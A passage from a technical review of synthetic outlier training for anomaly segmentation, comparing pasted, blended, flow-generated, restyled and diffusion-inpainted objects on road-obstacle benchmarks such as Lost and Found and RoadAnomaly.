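| Natural Synthetic Anomalies | 97.2 |

The seven-point difference between averaged patches and Poisson image interpolation comes closest to measuring the effect of blending, because both methods take a patch from the same position in another image. The larger gap between hard-edged patches and Natural Synthetic Anomalies combines several effects, because Natural Synthetic Anomalies also come from a second image, vary in size and have labels that reflect how much each pixel changed. With yes-or-no labels, they reached 95.9%.

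Schlüter and colleagues note that patches made with Poisson image interpolation can be so subtle that they look like normal variation, in which case the network learns to flag faultless products. The effect of hard edges varied by product. Training on hard-edged patches gave a score of 100% on bottles, against 97.7% for Natural Synthetic Anomalies, but only 53.1% on carpets, hardly better than guessing, against 95.6%.

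The hard-edged patches did much worse in this test than in the original CutPaste, which reached 95.2%. The implementations differ in several ways, including an important one: the original uses only the classifier's features, not its output. DenseHybrid and RPL showed similar results on roads, where outputs trained only to separate pasted pixels from the rest generalized poorly. How a detector computes its score may matter as much as how well the pasted objects' edges blend in.

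### Later work on stand-in defects

Researchers have since looked for ways to detect when a network is overfitting to synthetic anomalies. In *Many tasks make light work*, Baugh, Tan and colleagues (2023) created five kinds of artificial anomaly in medical images, including Poisson-blended patches, local distortions and gradual changes in brightness. They trained on some kinds and validated on the others. A network that had learned only the traces of its training anomalies would score badly in validation, so they could use the score to decide when to stop training, without needing examples of real disease.

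Training on more kinds of synthetic outliers did not always help. On brain scans, networks trained on one kind and validated on four reached a pixel-level AP of 76.2% on real tumors, while those trained on four and validated on one reached 52.5%. On chest X-rays, networks trained on four kinds were slightly better at finding diseased patients. Driving perception models could be trained on pasted objects and validated on objects inserted another way.

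Industrial researchers still paste and blend defects into images, but the defects can now come from image generators. In *FLASH*, Das, Gangireddy and colleagues (2026) generated a small set of defects, cut them out and blended them into many normal images. They used these images to choose the threshold at which a detector reports a defect. Thresholds chosen this way gave an image-level F1 score of 78.1% on real defects, compared with 83.6% for thresholds chosen with real defects. The comparison shows that pasted defects can be realistic enough for choosing a threshold, but it doesn't isolate the effect of their edges.

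### Street scenes

No experiment on real street photographs seems to compare hard, blended and mixed edges in outlier training while keeping everything else the same. Bikandi and colleagues softened the edges in rendered street scenes, but this alone did not raise AP.

The closest test on photographs is in *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (Lis, Honari and colleagues, 2020). Their method inpaints the road piece by piece, which tends to erase any obstacle, and a second network compares the result with the original photograph. They trained this network by pasting people, vehicles, traffic lights and signs from Cityscapes onto the road as small obstacles. They found that the pasted objects' sharp edges made the network "oversensitive to high-frequency appearance variations" (fine detail), so it raised false alarms on rough road surfaces.

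To remedy this, they blurred both the training and test images and added noise to the training images. The table shows the results when they left out one of these steps. Road Obstacles is their own set of photographs, with more varied road surfaces than Lost and Found. All values are percentages and cover only the road area.

| Training | Road Obstacles, AP | FPR95 | Lost and Found, AP |
|---|---|---|---|
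| Blur and noise | 84.7 | 2.3 | 84.8 |
| No blur | 80.5 | 2.2 | 86.0 |
| No noise | 77.7 | 14.8 | 85.0 |

Both steps improved results on rough roads and slightly hurt them on smooth ones. Adding noise mattered more, since leaving it out multiplied false alarms at high recall by six. In snow, both steps made results worse.

The experiment suggests that paste edges can cause false alarms on unfamiliar roads, even when the detector still finds the obstacles. But Lis and colleagues applied blur and noise to the whole image, not just to the edges of the objects. This would make a network less sensitive to rough asphalt even if the pasted objects had perfect edges, so the size of the edge effect remains unknown.

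Lis, Honari and colleagues (2022) kept the added noise for a later detector, described in *Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection*. They also chose objects that were already the right size for their place on the road, which avoids the traces that resizing leaves.

Some blending methods may work poorly for driving. Poisson blending could give a pasted box the color of the asphalt while its label still marks it as unknown, which would train the detector to flag ordinary road. Gaussian blending is a problem for small objects. On a 24-by-32-pixel suitcase, a soft band reaching two pixels inward covers 27% of the object, and it is unclear how to label those mixed pixels. In a related experiment with fixed cameras, Kassel and Werman left the inpainted band out of the loss for this reason.

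Mixing several kinds of edge takes little effort and improved results in both kitchen experiments. For driving, a more informative test would also paste in cars that keep the label "car", because otherwise the varied edges would appear only on unknown objects.

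## Training on pasted pieces of ordinary street scenes

A COCO suitcase pasted into a Cityscapes street stands out in at least two ways. It belongs to no known class, and it has been cut out and pasted. *Self-Supervised Likelihood Estimation with Energy Guidance for Anomaly Segmentation in Urban Scenes*, by Tu, Li and colleagues, removes the first difference by training its detector, SLEEG, on patches copied from some Cityscapes images and pasted into others with the label "unknown". The patches show cars, walls, trees and road, photographed with the same camera set-up as the street around them.

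SLEEG finds real unknown objects about as well as some detectors trained on COCO objects, even though training on pasted pieces of ordinary street scenes seems likely to teach a detector that familiar objects are unknown. AnomalyMix filters its COCO pictures to avoid this problem, so that it doesn't paste in cars labeled unknown.

The idea came from Tu and colleagues' observation that pasting the same patch at different positions in a street image changed the entropy of an ordinary segmentation network's predictions. Such a network uses a pixel's surroundings as well as its content, so a familiar patch can look unfamiliar in the wrong place.

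### From random patches to labels

For each training image, SLEEG crops ten rectangles at random from other images. In each rectangle, it finds the Harris corners, which are points where the brightness changes sharply in more than one direction, such as the corner of a window. It then cuts out the smallest convex polygon that contains all these corners and pastes it at a random position. Tu and colleagues mention no blending, so the polygons presumably have hard edges.

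Some pasted pixels fit their new place well, for instance when road lands on road. Labeling them unknown would train the detector to flag ordinary road, so SLEEG refines the mask. It takes the current anomaly scores $s_i$ of all pasted pixels and looks for the threshold that divides them into the two most uniform groups:

$$\eta^* = \arg\min_\eta \Big[\operatorname{Var}(s_i : s_i \ge \eta) + \operatorname{Var}(s_i : s_i < \eta)\Big]$$

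For example, if the scores are 1, 2, 2, 7, 8 and 9, the threshold falls between 2 and 7. The upper group keeps the label "unknown", while the lower group gets no label and is excluded from the loss. For the first 6,000 of 40,000 training steps, the score is the segmentation network's energy, because the new detector's own scores are still unstable.

### Two estimates of one probability

SLEEG freezes the segmentation network and adds a small output head, which reads the network's features $f$ at each pixel and produces two numbers, $h_0$ for known and $h_1$ for unknown. The quantity it should estimate is

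$$p(\text{unknown} \mid f) = \frac{p(f, \text{unknown})}{p(f)}$$

Up to a constant factor, $e^{h_1}$ stands for the numerator. There are two ways to get the denominator, and SLEEG uses both. The first estimator takes it from the head alone:

$$p_a = \frac{e^{h_1}}{e^{h_0} + e^{h_1}}$$

This is an ordinary yes-or-no classifier, trained with cross-entropy. The second estimator takes the denominator from the class logits $z_k$ of the frozen network:

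$$\log p_t = h_1 - \log \sum_k e^{z_k} + C = h_1 + E + C$$

Here $h_1$ is a correction to the familiar energy score $E$. The constant $C$ is unknown, but it cancels when the loss compares the average over known pixels with the average over pasted ones:

$$\ell = \max\Big(0,\; \overline{(h_1 + E)}_{\text{known}} - \overline{(h_1 + E)}_{\text{pasted}} + 15\Big)$$

Suppose the frozen network gives known pixels an average energy of −12 and pasted pixels −8. The energy already provides 4 of the required 15 points of separation, so the head has to learn only the other 11. This is the "energy guidance" of the title. When Tu and colleagues trained the head to learn a fixed gap of 15 regardless of the energy, AP on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images fell from 70.9% to 65.2%. The final anomaly score is $\log p_a + 0.5 \log p_t$, without the constant.

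### Scores beside detectors trained on COCO objects

The table gives AP in percent. The energy score in the first row comes from SLEEG's own segmentation network before any outlier training.

| Detector | Outliers in training | Lost and Found, validation | Lost and Found, test | Static, test | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | None | 31.0 | – | – | 18.9 |
| SLEEG | Cityscapes patches | 70.9 | 59.7 | 68.9 | 38.1 |
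| PEBAL | COCO objects | 58.8 | 44.2 | 92.4 | 45.1 |
| RPL | COCO objects and photographs | 70.6 | 54.0 | 96.0 | 71.6 |

(Tu and colleagues appear to list RPL's validation scores for Lost and Found and Static the wrong way round. The table uses the order found elsewhere.)

Training on familiar patches more than doubled AP on real objects in Lost and Found and doubled it on RoadAnomaly. So a detector can learn to find unknown objects without training on pasted foreign ones. This conclusion applies only to whole objects, because a polygon that joins half a car to a piece of wall belongs to no class as a whole. The procedure also doesn't exclude the occasional object from Cityscapes' void class.

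By FPR95, SLEEG does worse than PEBAL on the pasted objects in Static (10.5% against 1.7%) but better on the real objects in Lost and Found (6.7% against 7.6%). Tu and colleagues attribute SLEEG's weakness on Static to the test objects, which come from Pascal VOC and resemble the COCO objects that the other detectors trained on. But PEBAL's training material excluded the test classes. Another possibility is that Pascal VOC and COCO photographs share a camera style that stands out in Cityscapes, and that SLEEG couldn't learn to detect it from its training data. The comparison can't establish the cause, because PEBAL also uses a different network.

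SLEEG scores far below RPL on RoadAnomaly. The unusual objects in that dataset are large and varied, and many appear in places that look nothing like Cityscapes. Learning what belongs on a German street may help less there than training on many kinds of object.

### Does the detector use the cut edge?

The doubt about pasting remains even without novel objects, because among the labeled pixels the unknown ones are still exactly the pasted ones, as in AnomalyMix. The mask refinement doesn't change this, because it only deletes labels, so a network that marks a whole polygon as unknown incurs no loss on the ignored part.

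The refinement could still weaken the shortcut. Where road lands on road, only paste artifacts separate the patch from its surroundings, so these are the pixels that most directly reward a network for detecting artifacts. Tu and colleagues tested the refinement and the patch shape separately:

| Training outliers | Lost and Found, AP | FPR95 | RoadAnomaly, AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 31.0 | 27.0 | 18.9 | 79.9 |
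| Void regions, not pasted | 47.3 | 19.3 | 21.3 | 69.1 |
| Squares | 45.7 | 25.4 | 18.2 | 67.9 |
| Squares, refined | 62.5 | 13.8 | 34.8 | 47.8 |
| Polygons | 61.9 | 13.3 | 35.9 | 44.8 |
| Polygons, refined | 70.9 | 10.9 | 38.1 | 42.6 |

Unrefined polygons already double the AP of the untrained score on Lost and Found, so the method works without refinement. Refinement helps squares much more than polygons, by 17 points compared with 9 on the same dataset.

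On RoadAnomaly, training with unrefined squares gives a slightly lower AP than the untrained energy score, while polygons from the same images nearly double the squares' AP. Tu and colleagues suspect that the network learns a "useless shape-related prior", meaning that it learns to detect squares. This is some of the best evidence from real street photographs that a network will use the outline of a paste when the outline is predictable enough. The comparison doesn't test shape alone, however, because cutting along the outermost corners also trims off featureless margins of road and sky, which is part of what refinement does.

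Even with varied polygons, the network may respond partly to the cut edge and partly to the mismatch between a patch and where it is pasted. Pasting patches where they fit, such as road onto road at the same distance from the camera, and labeling them as known could separate the two effects. SLEEG's refinement looks for such pixels but discards them.

The distinction matters less for objects on the road, since a detector of mismatches should find a crate on asphalt too. It should also find a familiar object in a strange position, such as a traffic sign lying in the lane. A driver would want to know about the sign, but a benchmark that scores strictly by class would count the detection as a false alarm.

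### How much comes from the pretrained network

SLEEG never changes the segmentation network, so its scores could depend more on that network than on the patches. Testing its two estimators separately helps to check this. On the Lost and Found validation images, the yes-or-no classifier alone reaches an AP of 57.5% without using the class logits, compared with 31.0% for the untrained energy score. Its FPR95 is only slightly better, at 25.7% compared with 27.0%. The energy-based estimator has a lower AP (47.9%) but a better FPR95 (18.4%). Together, the two estimators reach an AP of 70.9% and an FPR95 of 10.9%.

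The gain also appears with other segmentation networks. AP rose from 23.3% to 72.5% with OCRNet, from 22.7% to 65.8% with ISANet and from 21.8% to 63.1% with FCN, an older design. The information behind this gain isn't in the networks' logits, but it may already be in their features, since the head can only use what the frozen layers pass on. GMMSeg, which models the features of each known class and trains on no outliers, reaches 55.6% on the Lost and Found test images, only four points below SLEEG.

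Tu and colleagues also trained DenseHybrid on their patches instead of ADE20K objects. On the Lost and Found validation images, AP was 56.2% with plain polygons and 60.5% with refined ones, against a published 63.8% with ADE20K. FPR95 differed much more, at 22.2% and 18.6% against 6.1%. Familiar patches were nearly as good for finding most of the unknown pixels but much worse for the hardest ones. Real objects may help with the hardest pixels because they are more varied, but another team trained the published model, which could explain some of the gap.

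### Outliers sampled from a normalizing flow

Training outliers can do without recognizable content altogether. Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić, in *Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP*, generated theirs with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that converts an image patch $x$ into random noise $v$ of the same size. Running it backward turns noise into a patch. Because the conversion is invertible, the probability density of any patch has an exact formula:

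$$p(x) = p(v)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial v}{\partial x}\right|$$

Grcić, Bevandić and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data*, developed this into a method called NFlowJS. At each training step, the flow generates a rectangle between 16 and 216 pixels on a side, and the program pastes it at a random place in a street image. The flow and the segmentation network then learn together. The flow's loss is

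$$\ell_{\text{flow}} = -\log p(x_c) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{patch}} \mathrm{JS}(U, p_i)$$

where $x_c$ is the piece of street under the rectangle, $U$ is the uniform distribution over the classes, $p_i$ is the segmentation network's prediction at pixel $i$, and $\lambda$ is 0.03. The first term pulls the samples toward ordinary street scenery. The second pulls them toward patches that the segmentation network can't classify. The results lie at the border between the two: abstract patterns with something of road, sky, cars and buildings in them.

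JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69. The limit is useful because some samples look just like road. The more common Kullback-Leibler divergence has no upper limit, so a few such samples could lower the segmentation network's confidence on real road.

NFlowJS has an AP of 85.5% and an FPR95 of 0.4% on the obstacle track's test images. Its AP is about the same as that of Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk's method, which trained on COCO photographs. But for this benchmark, NFlowJS was trained on 25,231 known images from three street datasets, which should help with unfamiliar roads. With Cityscapes as its only street data, its AP on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found test images was 39.4%, well below SLEEG's 59.7%.

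Comparisons that keep the network and its known training data similar show the value of the flow samples more clearly. *Real time dense anomaly detection by learning on synthetic negative data* (Delić, Grcić and Šegvić, 2023) reports several such comparisons on the simulated street scenes of StreetHazards. The table combines them with two from the NFlowJS experiments and gives AP in percent.

| Test | No outliers | ADE20K objects | Flow samples |
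|---|---|---|---|
| Animals pasted into street photographs | 5.0 | 33.8 | 30.2 |
| Boats and harbors in aerial photographs | 35.1 | 38.4 | 44.1 |
| StreetHazards, DenseHybrid | – | 23.8 | 16.7 |
| StreetHazards, trained without the energy loss, hybrid score | – | 24.6 | 12.1 |
| StreetHazards, the same model, outlier head alone | – | 22.5 | 3.8 |

Detectors trained with flow samples do almost as well on the pasted animals as those trained with real objects. However, a detector that had learned to recognize signs of pasting would have an advantage on this test. On StreetHazards, where the unknown objects are not pasted, the flow samples do clearly worse.

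The last row shows an outlier head that Delić and colleagues trained to tell flow samples from street pixels. It was almost useless for finding real 3D objects, with an FPR95 of 69.1%. The head seems to have learned a shortcut, since the samples are rectangles with an odd texture, which a network can easily recognize without learning anything about unfamiliar objects. Adding the energy score to the same head's output raised AP from 3.8% to 12.1%. SLEEG's classifier did not fail this way, perhaps because its polygons contain real street texture and are harder to spot.

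On the aerial photographs, the flow samples worked better than ADE20K objects. Grcić and colleagues point out that the ADE20K objects were photographed from a different perspective than the aerial scenes, which a network could use as a shortcut.

### Pasting real objects more carefully

Bikandi and colleagues kept the ADE20K objects and improved the pasting. Softening edges and matching colors in DenseHybrid's training images did not improve AP when applied singly, but each lowered FPR95 on the simulated pedestrians. Matching the colors lowered it from 21.1% to 14.5%, the largest drop from any single change, and blurring the edges lowered it to 17.7%. All six changes together lowered it to 7.7%. A detector that partly relies on mismatched colors will tend to miss unknown objects whose colors fit the scene, and these are likely to be among the last 5% to 10% that FPR95 depends on.

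They also tried leaving out the outlier head, which learns to separate pasted pixels from the rest. Training then only raised the logits of known pixels and lowered those of pasted ones. With all the pasting changes, this simpler detector reached an AP of 31.5% using the maximum logit, compared with 34.0% for the full model. The full model reached 34.9% when they ignored its outlier head and scored it by maximum logit too, so using the head at test time did not improve AP.

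On StreetHazards, better pasting raised DenseHybrid's AP from 31.4% to 37.4%, while SLEEG reaches 27.6% and NFlowJS 22.2%. The networks differ, but the order agrees with the matched comparisons on the same dataset. Detectors can learn a good deal from flow samples and familiar patches, but they still seem to learn more from varied real objects.

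## Matching the style of pasted objects to the camera

Objects from COCO and ADE20K don't look as if the Cityscapes camera had photographed them. Zhang and colleagues at Bosch redraw COCO objects in the style of Cityscapes before pasting them into street scenes with AnomalyMix.

Style here means color, contrast and texture, not content. A carmaker usually collects its training images with one camera model, which varies by supplier, so a driving dataset has a recognizable look. Zhang and colleagues argue that a network can use the difference between this look and COCO's as a shortcut for detecting pasted objects. They illustrate the difference with example pictures rather than measuring it, but they did test whether removing it helps.

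### Redrawing a COCO object

The redrawing uses ISSA, which Li, Zhang and colleagues originally developed to help segmentation networks cope with rain, snow and darkness (*Intra- & Extra-Source Exemplar-Based Style Synthesis for Improved Domain Generalization*, 2023). They redrew Cityscapes images in one another's styles to make the training set more varied.

ISSA is built on StyleGAN2, an image generator trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The generator $G$ takes two kinds of input. The latent codes $w$ are lists of numbers that act the same way at every position in the image, so they can set the overall colors and light but not the position of a car. The noise map $\varepsilon$ has a value for each position, so it can record the layout. Li and colleagues trained the generator on Cityscapes, froze it, and then trained an encoder that takes a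 photograph and estimates the codes and noise map that would reproduce it.

Left to itself, the encoder puts nearly everything into the noise map, including the colors, and exchanging the codes then makes no visible difference. To prevent this, Li and colleagues replace a random quarter of the noise map with pure noise during training, in patches of 4 by 4 values. The encoder then has to use the codes as well. A new image takes its codes from one picture and its noise map from another:

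$$x_{\text{new}} = G(w_{\text{Cityscapes}},\ \varepsilon_{\text{COCO}})$$

Li and colleagues found that restyled training images helped much more when the encoder was trained with masking. Their segmentation network, trained on Cityscapes, had an mIoU of 15.3% on night scenes from Zürich. Adding restyled images to the training data raised this to 17.4% with an encoder trained without masking and to 26.1% with one trained with masking.

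Zhang and colleagues used the Cityscapes version of the generator and encoder on COCO objects without retraining it. Neither had seen COCO, but Li and colleagues show that the pair can also restyle web pictures that look nothing like a German street, such as one of a polar bear. Zhang and colleagues left out objects partly hidden behind something else in the photograph.

### A loss that allows "none of these"

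After pasting the objects, Zhang and colleagues fine-tune only the final classification layer of a Cityscapes network. In a car, other perception tasks may share the earlier layers, and changing those layers could disturb the other tasks.

Their loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The sigmoid function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns the logit $z_{i,k}$ into a probability that pixel $i$ belongs to class $k$. Unlike softmax probabilities, these need not add up to one, so the network can answer "no" to all 19. On the set $N$ of pasted pixels, the loss is

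$$\ell_{\text{pasted}} = \frac{1}{K|N|}\sum_{i\in N}\ \sum_{k\in \text{top}_K(i)} -\log\sigma(-s\,z_{i,k})$$

where $\text{top}_K(i)$ contains the $K$ classes with the largest logits at that pixel. (Here $K$ is not the total number of classes.) Zhang and colleagues set $K$ to 5 and the slope $s$ to 2. The total loss is the ordinary segmentation loss on known pixels plus $\gamma\,\ell_{\text{pasted}}$, with $\gamma$ at 0.01 or 0.05 depending on the network.

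A suitcase pixel might have a road logit of 6, four more logits of 3, 1, 0 and −1, and another 14 at −4. The five largest logits contribute 12.0, 6.0, 2.1, 0.7 and 0.1, and the loss is the average of these contributions, 4.2. Most of it comes from the road logit, as Zhang and colleagues intended. The loss also pushes down the overall level of the logits. Nineteen equal logits of 3 would minimize the uniform-prediction loss of Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, but here they would give a loss of 6.0.

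Zhang and colleagues compared several values of $K$ using the energy score. AP was 64.1% with three classes, 69.9% with five, 68.3% with seven and 60.0% with all 19. They attribute the advantage over using all 19 to the focus on the worst cases. In the suitcase example, though, the 14 low logits contribute almost nothing, so including them mainly divides the loss by 3.8. A larger $\gamma$ might recover some of the difference.

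### The ablation

The experiment that bears on the doubt about pasting compares two detectors, both DeepLabv3+ segmentation networks with a ResNet101 encoder. One was trained on plain COCO objects and the other on redrawn ones. The test images are the real photographs in Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Zhang and colleagues computed five anomaly scores from each detector, including a new one, the largest logit minus the smallest. A small difference indicates an unknown object, because its logits should all be low and close together. On the border between two known classes, the largest logit is often low too, but the smallest is much lower, so the difference is larger.

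| Score | AP, plain | AP, redrawn | FPR95, plain | FPR95, redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 32.3 | 51.2 | 20.8 | 18.0 |
| Entropy | 47.1 | 63.5 | 19.8 | 16.9 |
| Maximum logit | 51.8 | 67.4 | 12.6 | 9.4 |
| Energy | 52.3 | 69.9 | 11.9 | 8.4 |
| Largest minus smallest logit | 45.0 | 66.3 | 9.1 | 5.7 |

AP rose by 15.6 to 21.3 points, and FPR95 fell by about three points with every score. The five rows are all computed from the same two sets of logits, so they are not independent confirmations.

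This is a close test of the shortcut claim because only the appearance of the training objects changes. The street scenes, network, loss and pasting procedure stay the same, and the test objects are real.

Training with the plain objects doubled the energy score's AP from the 25.8% it has without outlier training, and redrawing them added another 17.6 points. The style difference seems to have reduced the benefit of the plain objects without eliminating it.

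Most of the gain comes at strict thresholds. When set to catch 95% of the unknown pixels, the detector trained on redrawn objects also flags 8.4% of the known ones. Unknown pixels make up about 0.3% of the total, so its precision is roughly 3%. Plain pasting gives 2%, and neither detector would be usable in a car at that setting.

The measurement also has some weaknesses. The ablation very probably uses the 100 public validation images, which show only seven kinds of object, because the scores that Zhang and colleagues list for earlier detectors match results on those images. They compared values of $K$ on the same benchmark with redrawn objects, so the chosen value may suit the plain version less well. The choice of $K$ moved AP by about six points, much less than redrawing did. They give one result per setting and no spread between training runs.

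### Other explanations for the gain

Redrawn objects still have hard outlines, random positions and no shadows on the road, and exchanging the codes does not match their lighting to the spot where they are pasted. If the network relies on these artifacts once the style difference is gone, the ablation understates the total harm from pasting. Zhang and colleagues write that fully closing the gap between synthetic and real outliers remains a challenge.

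The generator may also add artifacts. ISSA reproduces even Cityscapes images imperfectly, and Li and colleagues trained it only at 128 by 256 and 256 by 512 pixels, while Cityscapes photographs are 1024 by 2048. Since the rest of the photograph is real, a network could learn to recognize a redrawn suitcase by these artifacts. The improvement suggests that they are less harmful than COCO's style, or that the frozen layers pass on less of them.

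A generator trained only on street scenes could also make the objects harder to tell from their surroundings, for instance by giving a giraffe some of the texture of a wall. Outliers closer to the known classes may be better training material, in which case less of the gain would come from style. Zhang and colleagues could test this by redrawing each COCO object with its own codes, $G(w_{\text{COCO}}, \varepsilon_{\text{COCO}})$. These objects would carry the generator's traces but keep the COCO style, so any remaining difference in results from the Cityscapes version would come from style alone.

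The hardest alternative explanation to exclude is that the redrawn objects look more like the test objects. Lost and Found shares its camera set-up with Cityscapes, so redrawing a suitcase in Cityscapes style also makes it look more like a suitcase in the test. Training on examples that resemble the test usually helps, whether or not the network was using a shortcut before. Chan and colleagues note that even simple detectors do well on Lost and Found, and attribute this to its similarity to Cityscapes.

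Matching pasted objects to the camera's style stops the network from using style to tell known from unknown, and it also makes the objects look more like the test camera's images. Redrawing the streets in COCO's style while leaving the COCO objects unchanged could separate these effects, because it would produce only the first. ISSA can probably do this, since Li and colleagues have already redrawn Cityscapes images in the style of landscape photographs from the web. But the network would then train on streets that look unlike the test streets, so a poor result would be hard to interpret.

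### Other ways to remove the style difference

Nobody seems to have repeated the ablation with another network or dataset, but some methods avoid the style difference in other ways. Lis and colleagues cut their training obstacles out of Cityscapes itself, and so did Tu and colleagues for SLEEG. On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, SLEEG reaches an AP of 70.9%, almost the same as the 69.9% for redrawn COCO objects with the energy score. The networks and losses differ, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, both methods do clearly better than plain COCO pasting with PEBAL, at about 59%, and both paste material that looks as if it came from the Cityscapes camera.

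Matching colors alone may not be enough. When Bikandi and colleagues matched only colors in rendered street scenes, FPR95 improved but AP did not. ISSA also changes texture and contrast, which may explain why Zhang and colleagues saw a large gain in AP, although results on rendered and photographed streets are hard to compare. The more recent *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) uses a diffusion model to harmonize the pasted object with its surroundings.

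### RoadAnomaly and other cameras

If the gain comes from matching the test camera, it should be smaller on photographs from other cameras. RoadAnomaly would be a natural dataset for checking this. Zhang and colleagues report RoadAnomaly results for a second network, DeepLabv3+ with a WideResNet38 encoder. PEBAL uses the same architecture and trains on plain pasted objects.

| Detector | Lost and Found, AP | FPR95 | RoadAnomaly, AP | FPR95 |
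|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no outliers | 16.1 | 41.8 | 19.5 | 70.2 |
| PEBAL | 58.8 | 4.8 | 45.1 | 44.6 |
| Redrawn objects, energy | 70.9 | 5.9 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Redrawn objects, maximum logit | 71.9 | 6.4 | 43.8 | 39.0 |
| Redrawn objects, largest minus smallest | 70.8 | 5.5 | 38.4 | 43.4 |

With the energy score, the method's lead over PEBAL falls from 12 points of AP on Lost and Found to 1.3 on RoadAnomaly, and with the other two scores its AP is lower than PEBAL's. FPR95 improves with all three. This pattern would be expected if the method mainly helps with the Cityscapes camera, but the method also uses a different loss from PEBAL. Zhang and colleagues don't report RoadAnomaly results for a version trained on plain objects, so it is unknown whether redrawing helped, hurt or made no difference there.

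The paper attributes this result to domain shift. In its example pictures, the detector raises false alarms on unfamiliar fences and on a road surface full of small stones. One case is ambiguous because an umbrella in someone's hand could count as an unknown object or as part of the person. The paper suggests that logits in general may become less reliable on unfamiliar streets, which would explain why subtracting the smallest logit stops helping.

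Later work supports this explanation. Gao, Yan and He (2023), in *ATTA*, took the trained PEBAL network and adapted it to each test image. Many of its layers rescale their features using an average $\mu_{\text{train}}$ and a spread recorded during training. ATTA estimates the probability $P$ that the image $x$ comes from an unfamiliar domain and mixes in the image's own statistics accordingly:

$$\hat\mu = P\,\mu(x) + (1-P)\,\mu_{\text{train}}$$

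It treats the spread in the same way. This step alone raised PEBAL's AP on RoadAnomaly from 45.1% to 55.8%, and a short round of self-training on each image brought it to 59.1%. The pasted training objects were the same throughout, which means much of PEBAL's weakness on RoadAnomaly came from how the network handled unfamiliar images. On Lost and Found, AP rose less, from 58.8% to 65.6%.

Gao and colleagues also created a domain shift by adding smog, color changes and blur to the Fishyscapes Static images. PEBAL's AP fell from 92.1% to 57.0%, and its FPR95 rose from 1.5% to 97.2%. With ATTA, the figures on the altered images were 87.1% and 2.9%.

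The camera alone may matter as much as the place. Laskar and colleagues' ISSU dataset shows Indian roads, and they have a second test set filmed in India with a consumer dashcam. RbA, trained with outliers on images from ISSU's better cameras, had an AP over the whole scene of 79.1% on the ordinary test images but 37.7% on the dashcam images. FPR95 rose from 3.9% to 29.4%. Unknown pixels are about half as common in the dashcam set, which lowers AP somewhat but does not affect FPR95. Laskar and colleagues attribute the worse results to lower image quality.

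A carmaker would want to match the pasted objects to the camera in its own vehicles, not to Cityscapes. Li and colleagues took about seven days to train the encoder on two graphics processors and about as long to train the generator, but redrawing an image then takes a tenth of a second. The carmaker may not need to train a new generator for each camera. In the group's weather experiments, a generator and encoder trained on BDD100K, an American driving dataset, restyled Cityscapes images as usefully as the pair trained on Cityscapes.

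## Inpainting objects with a diffusion model: the POC experiments

Zhang and colleagues redrew COCO objects in Cityscapes style but still pasted them in, with hard outlines and no shadows. With inpainting, a generative model instead redraws part of a street photograph to add a new object, so nothing has to be cut out. In *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, de Jorge and colleagues built an inpainting pipeline called POC. They trained three existing detectors on its images and compared them with the same detectors trained on pasted COCO objects.

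### How a diffusion model fills a region

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. In training, a program mixes a picture $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

The step $t$ sets the amount of noise. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, the noisy picture $x_t$ is 0.8 times the original picture plus 0.6 times the noise $\varepsilon$. By the last step, almost none of the original is left. The network receives $x_t$, the step and a caption, and learns to predict $\varepsilon$. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each of perhaps 25 steps.

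The caption steers this process, because the same noisy blob could become a dog or a suitcase. Programs usually strengthen its influence by making one prediction with the caption and one without, and exaggerating the difference:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{none}} + w\,(\varepsilon_{\text{text}} - \varepsilon_{\text{none}})$$

A high $w$ makes the picture match the text more closely but can oversaturate its colors.

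Inpainting adds noise only inside a chosen region of the image. The network receives both this region and its clean surroundings at every step, so the object it generates tends to fit the light and perspective around it. POC uses Stable Diffusion, an openly available model that works on a compressed image in which each cell stands for 8 by 8 pixels. A decoder turns the cells back into pixels, so the finest texture of an inpainted object comes from the decoder, while the street around it has the texture the camera recorded.

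### The POC pipeline

1. Find the road. A program called GSAM (Grounded Segment Anything) outlines whatever a text prompt names, in this case "the road". Birds are the only objects that may appear elsewhere.
2. Choose a region of random size and position on the road, within limits that the user sets.
3. Crop a square around the region and have Stable Diffusion inpaint it, with a prompt such as "A good photo of a suitcase".
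4. Run GSAM again on the inpainted region to find the suitcase. The mask it returns becomes the label. If it finds no suitcase, the program discards the image.
5. Blend the result $\tilde{x}$ into the original photograph $x$.

The last step uses the same kind of formula as AnomalyMix, but $m$ is now the object's mask blurred with a Gaussian filter:

$$x^{\text{new}} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot \tilde{x}$$

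Stable Diffusion slightly changes everything in the square, including lane markings, so blending is needed to restore the original pixels away from the object. The soft edge also works better here than around a pasted object, because both images show road just outside the outline and mixing them leaves no halo of foreign background. De Jorge and colleagues note that some shadows and reflections survive the blending. However, a long shadow would be cut off beyond the blurred rim.

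The POC experiments also included passing the finished picture through the generator once more to even out remaining differences. In a human study, this made no significant difference in 71% of cases, added artifacts that clearly reduced realism in 25%, and improved the picture in 4%. For example, the extra pass made the lettering on shop and traffic signs illegible. InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits pictures from written instructions, was no better at adding objects. When asked to add a cat or a dog to the road, it tended to replace the Mercedes star on the camera car's hood with the animal.

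Another human study tested whether placing objects on the road looks more realistic than placing them at random. Shown pairs of images, participants preferred the road placement in 43% of cases and the random one in 18%, with no clear preference in the other 39%. The many undecided cases are unsurprising, since road fills so much of a Cityscapes image that a random position is often plausible. The comparison is also noisy because Stable Diffusion generates a different object when the position changes.

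The sizes of the inpainted objects are only partly realistic. Given the same region, the model drew a bird much smaller than a garbage bin, but it tends to fill the region, so the region's random size still affects the object's size.

### The same detectors with different outliers

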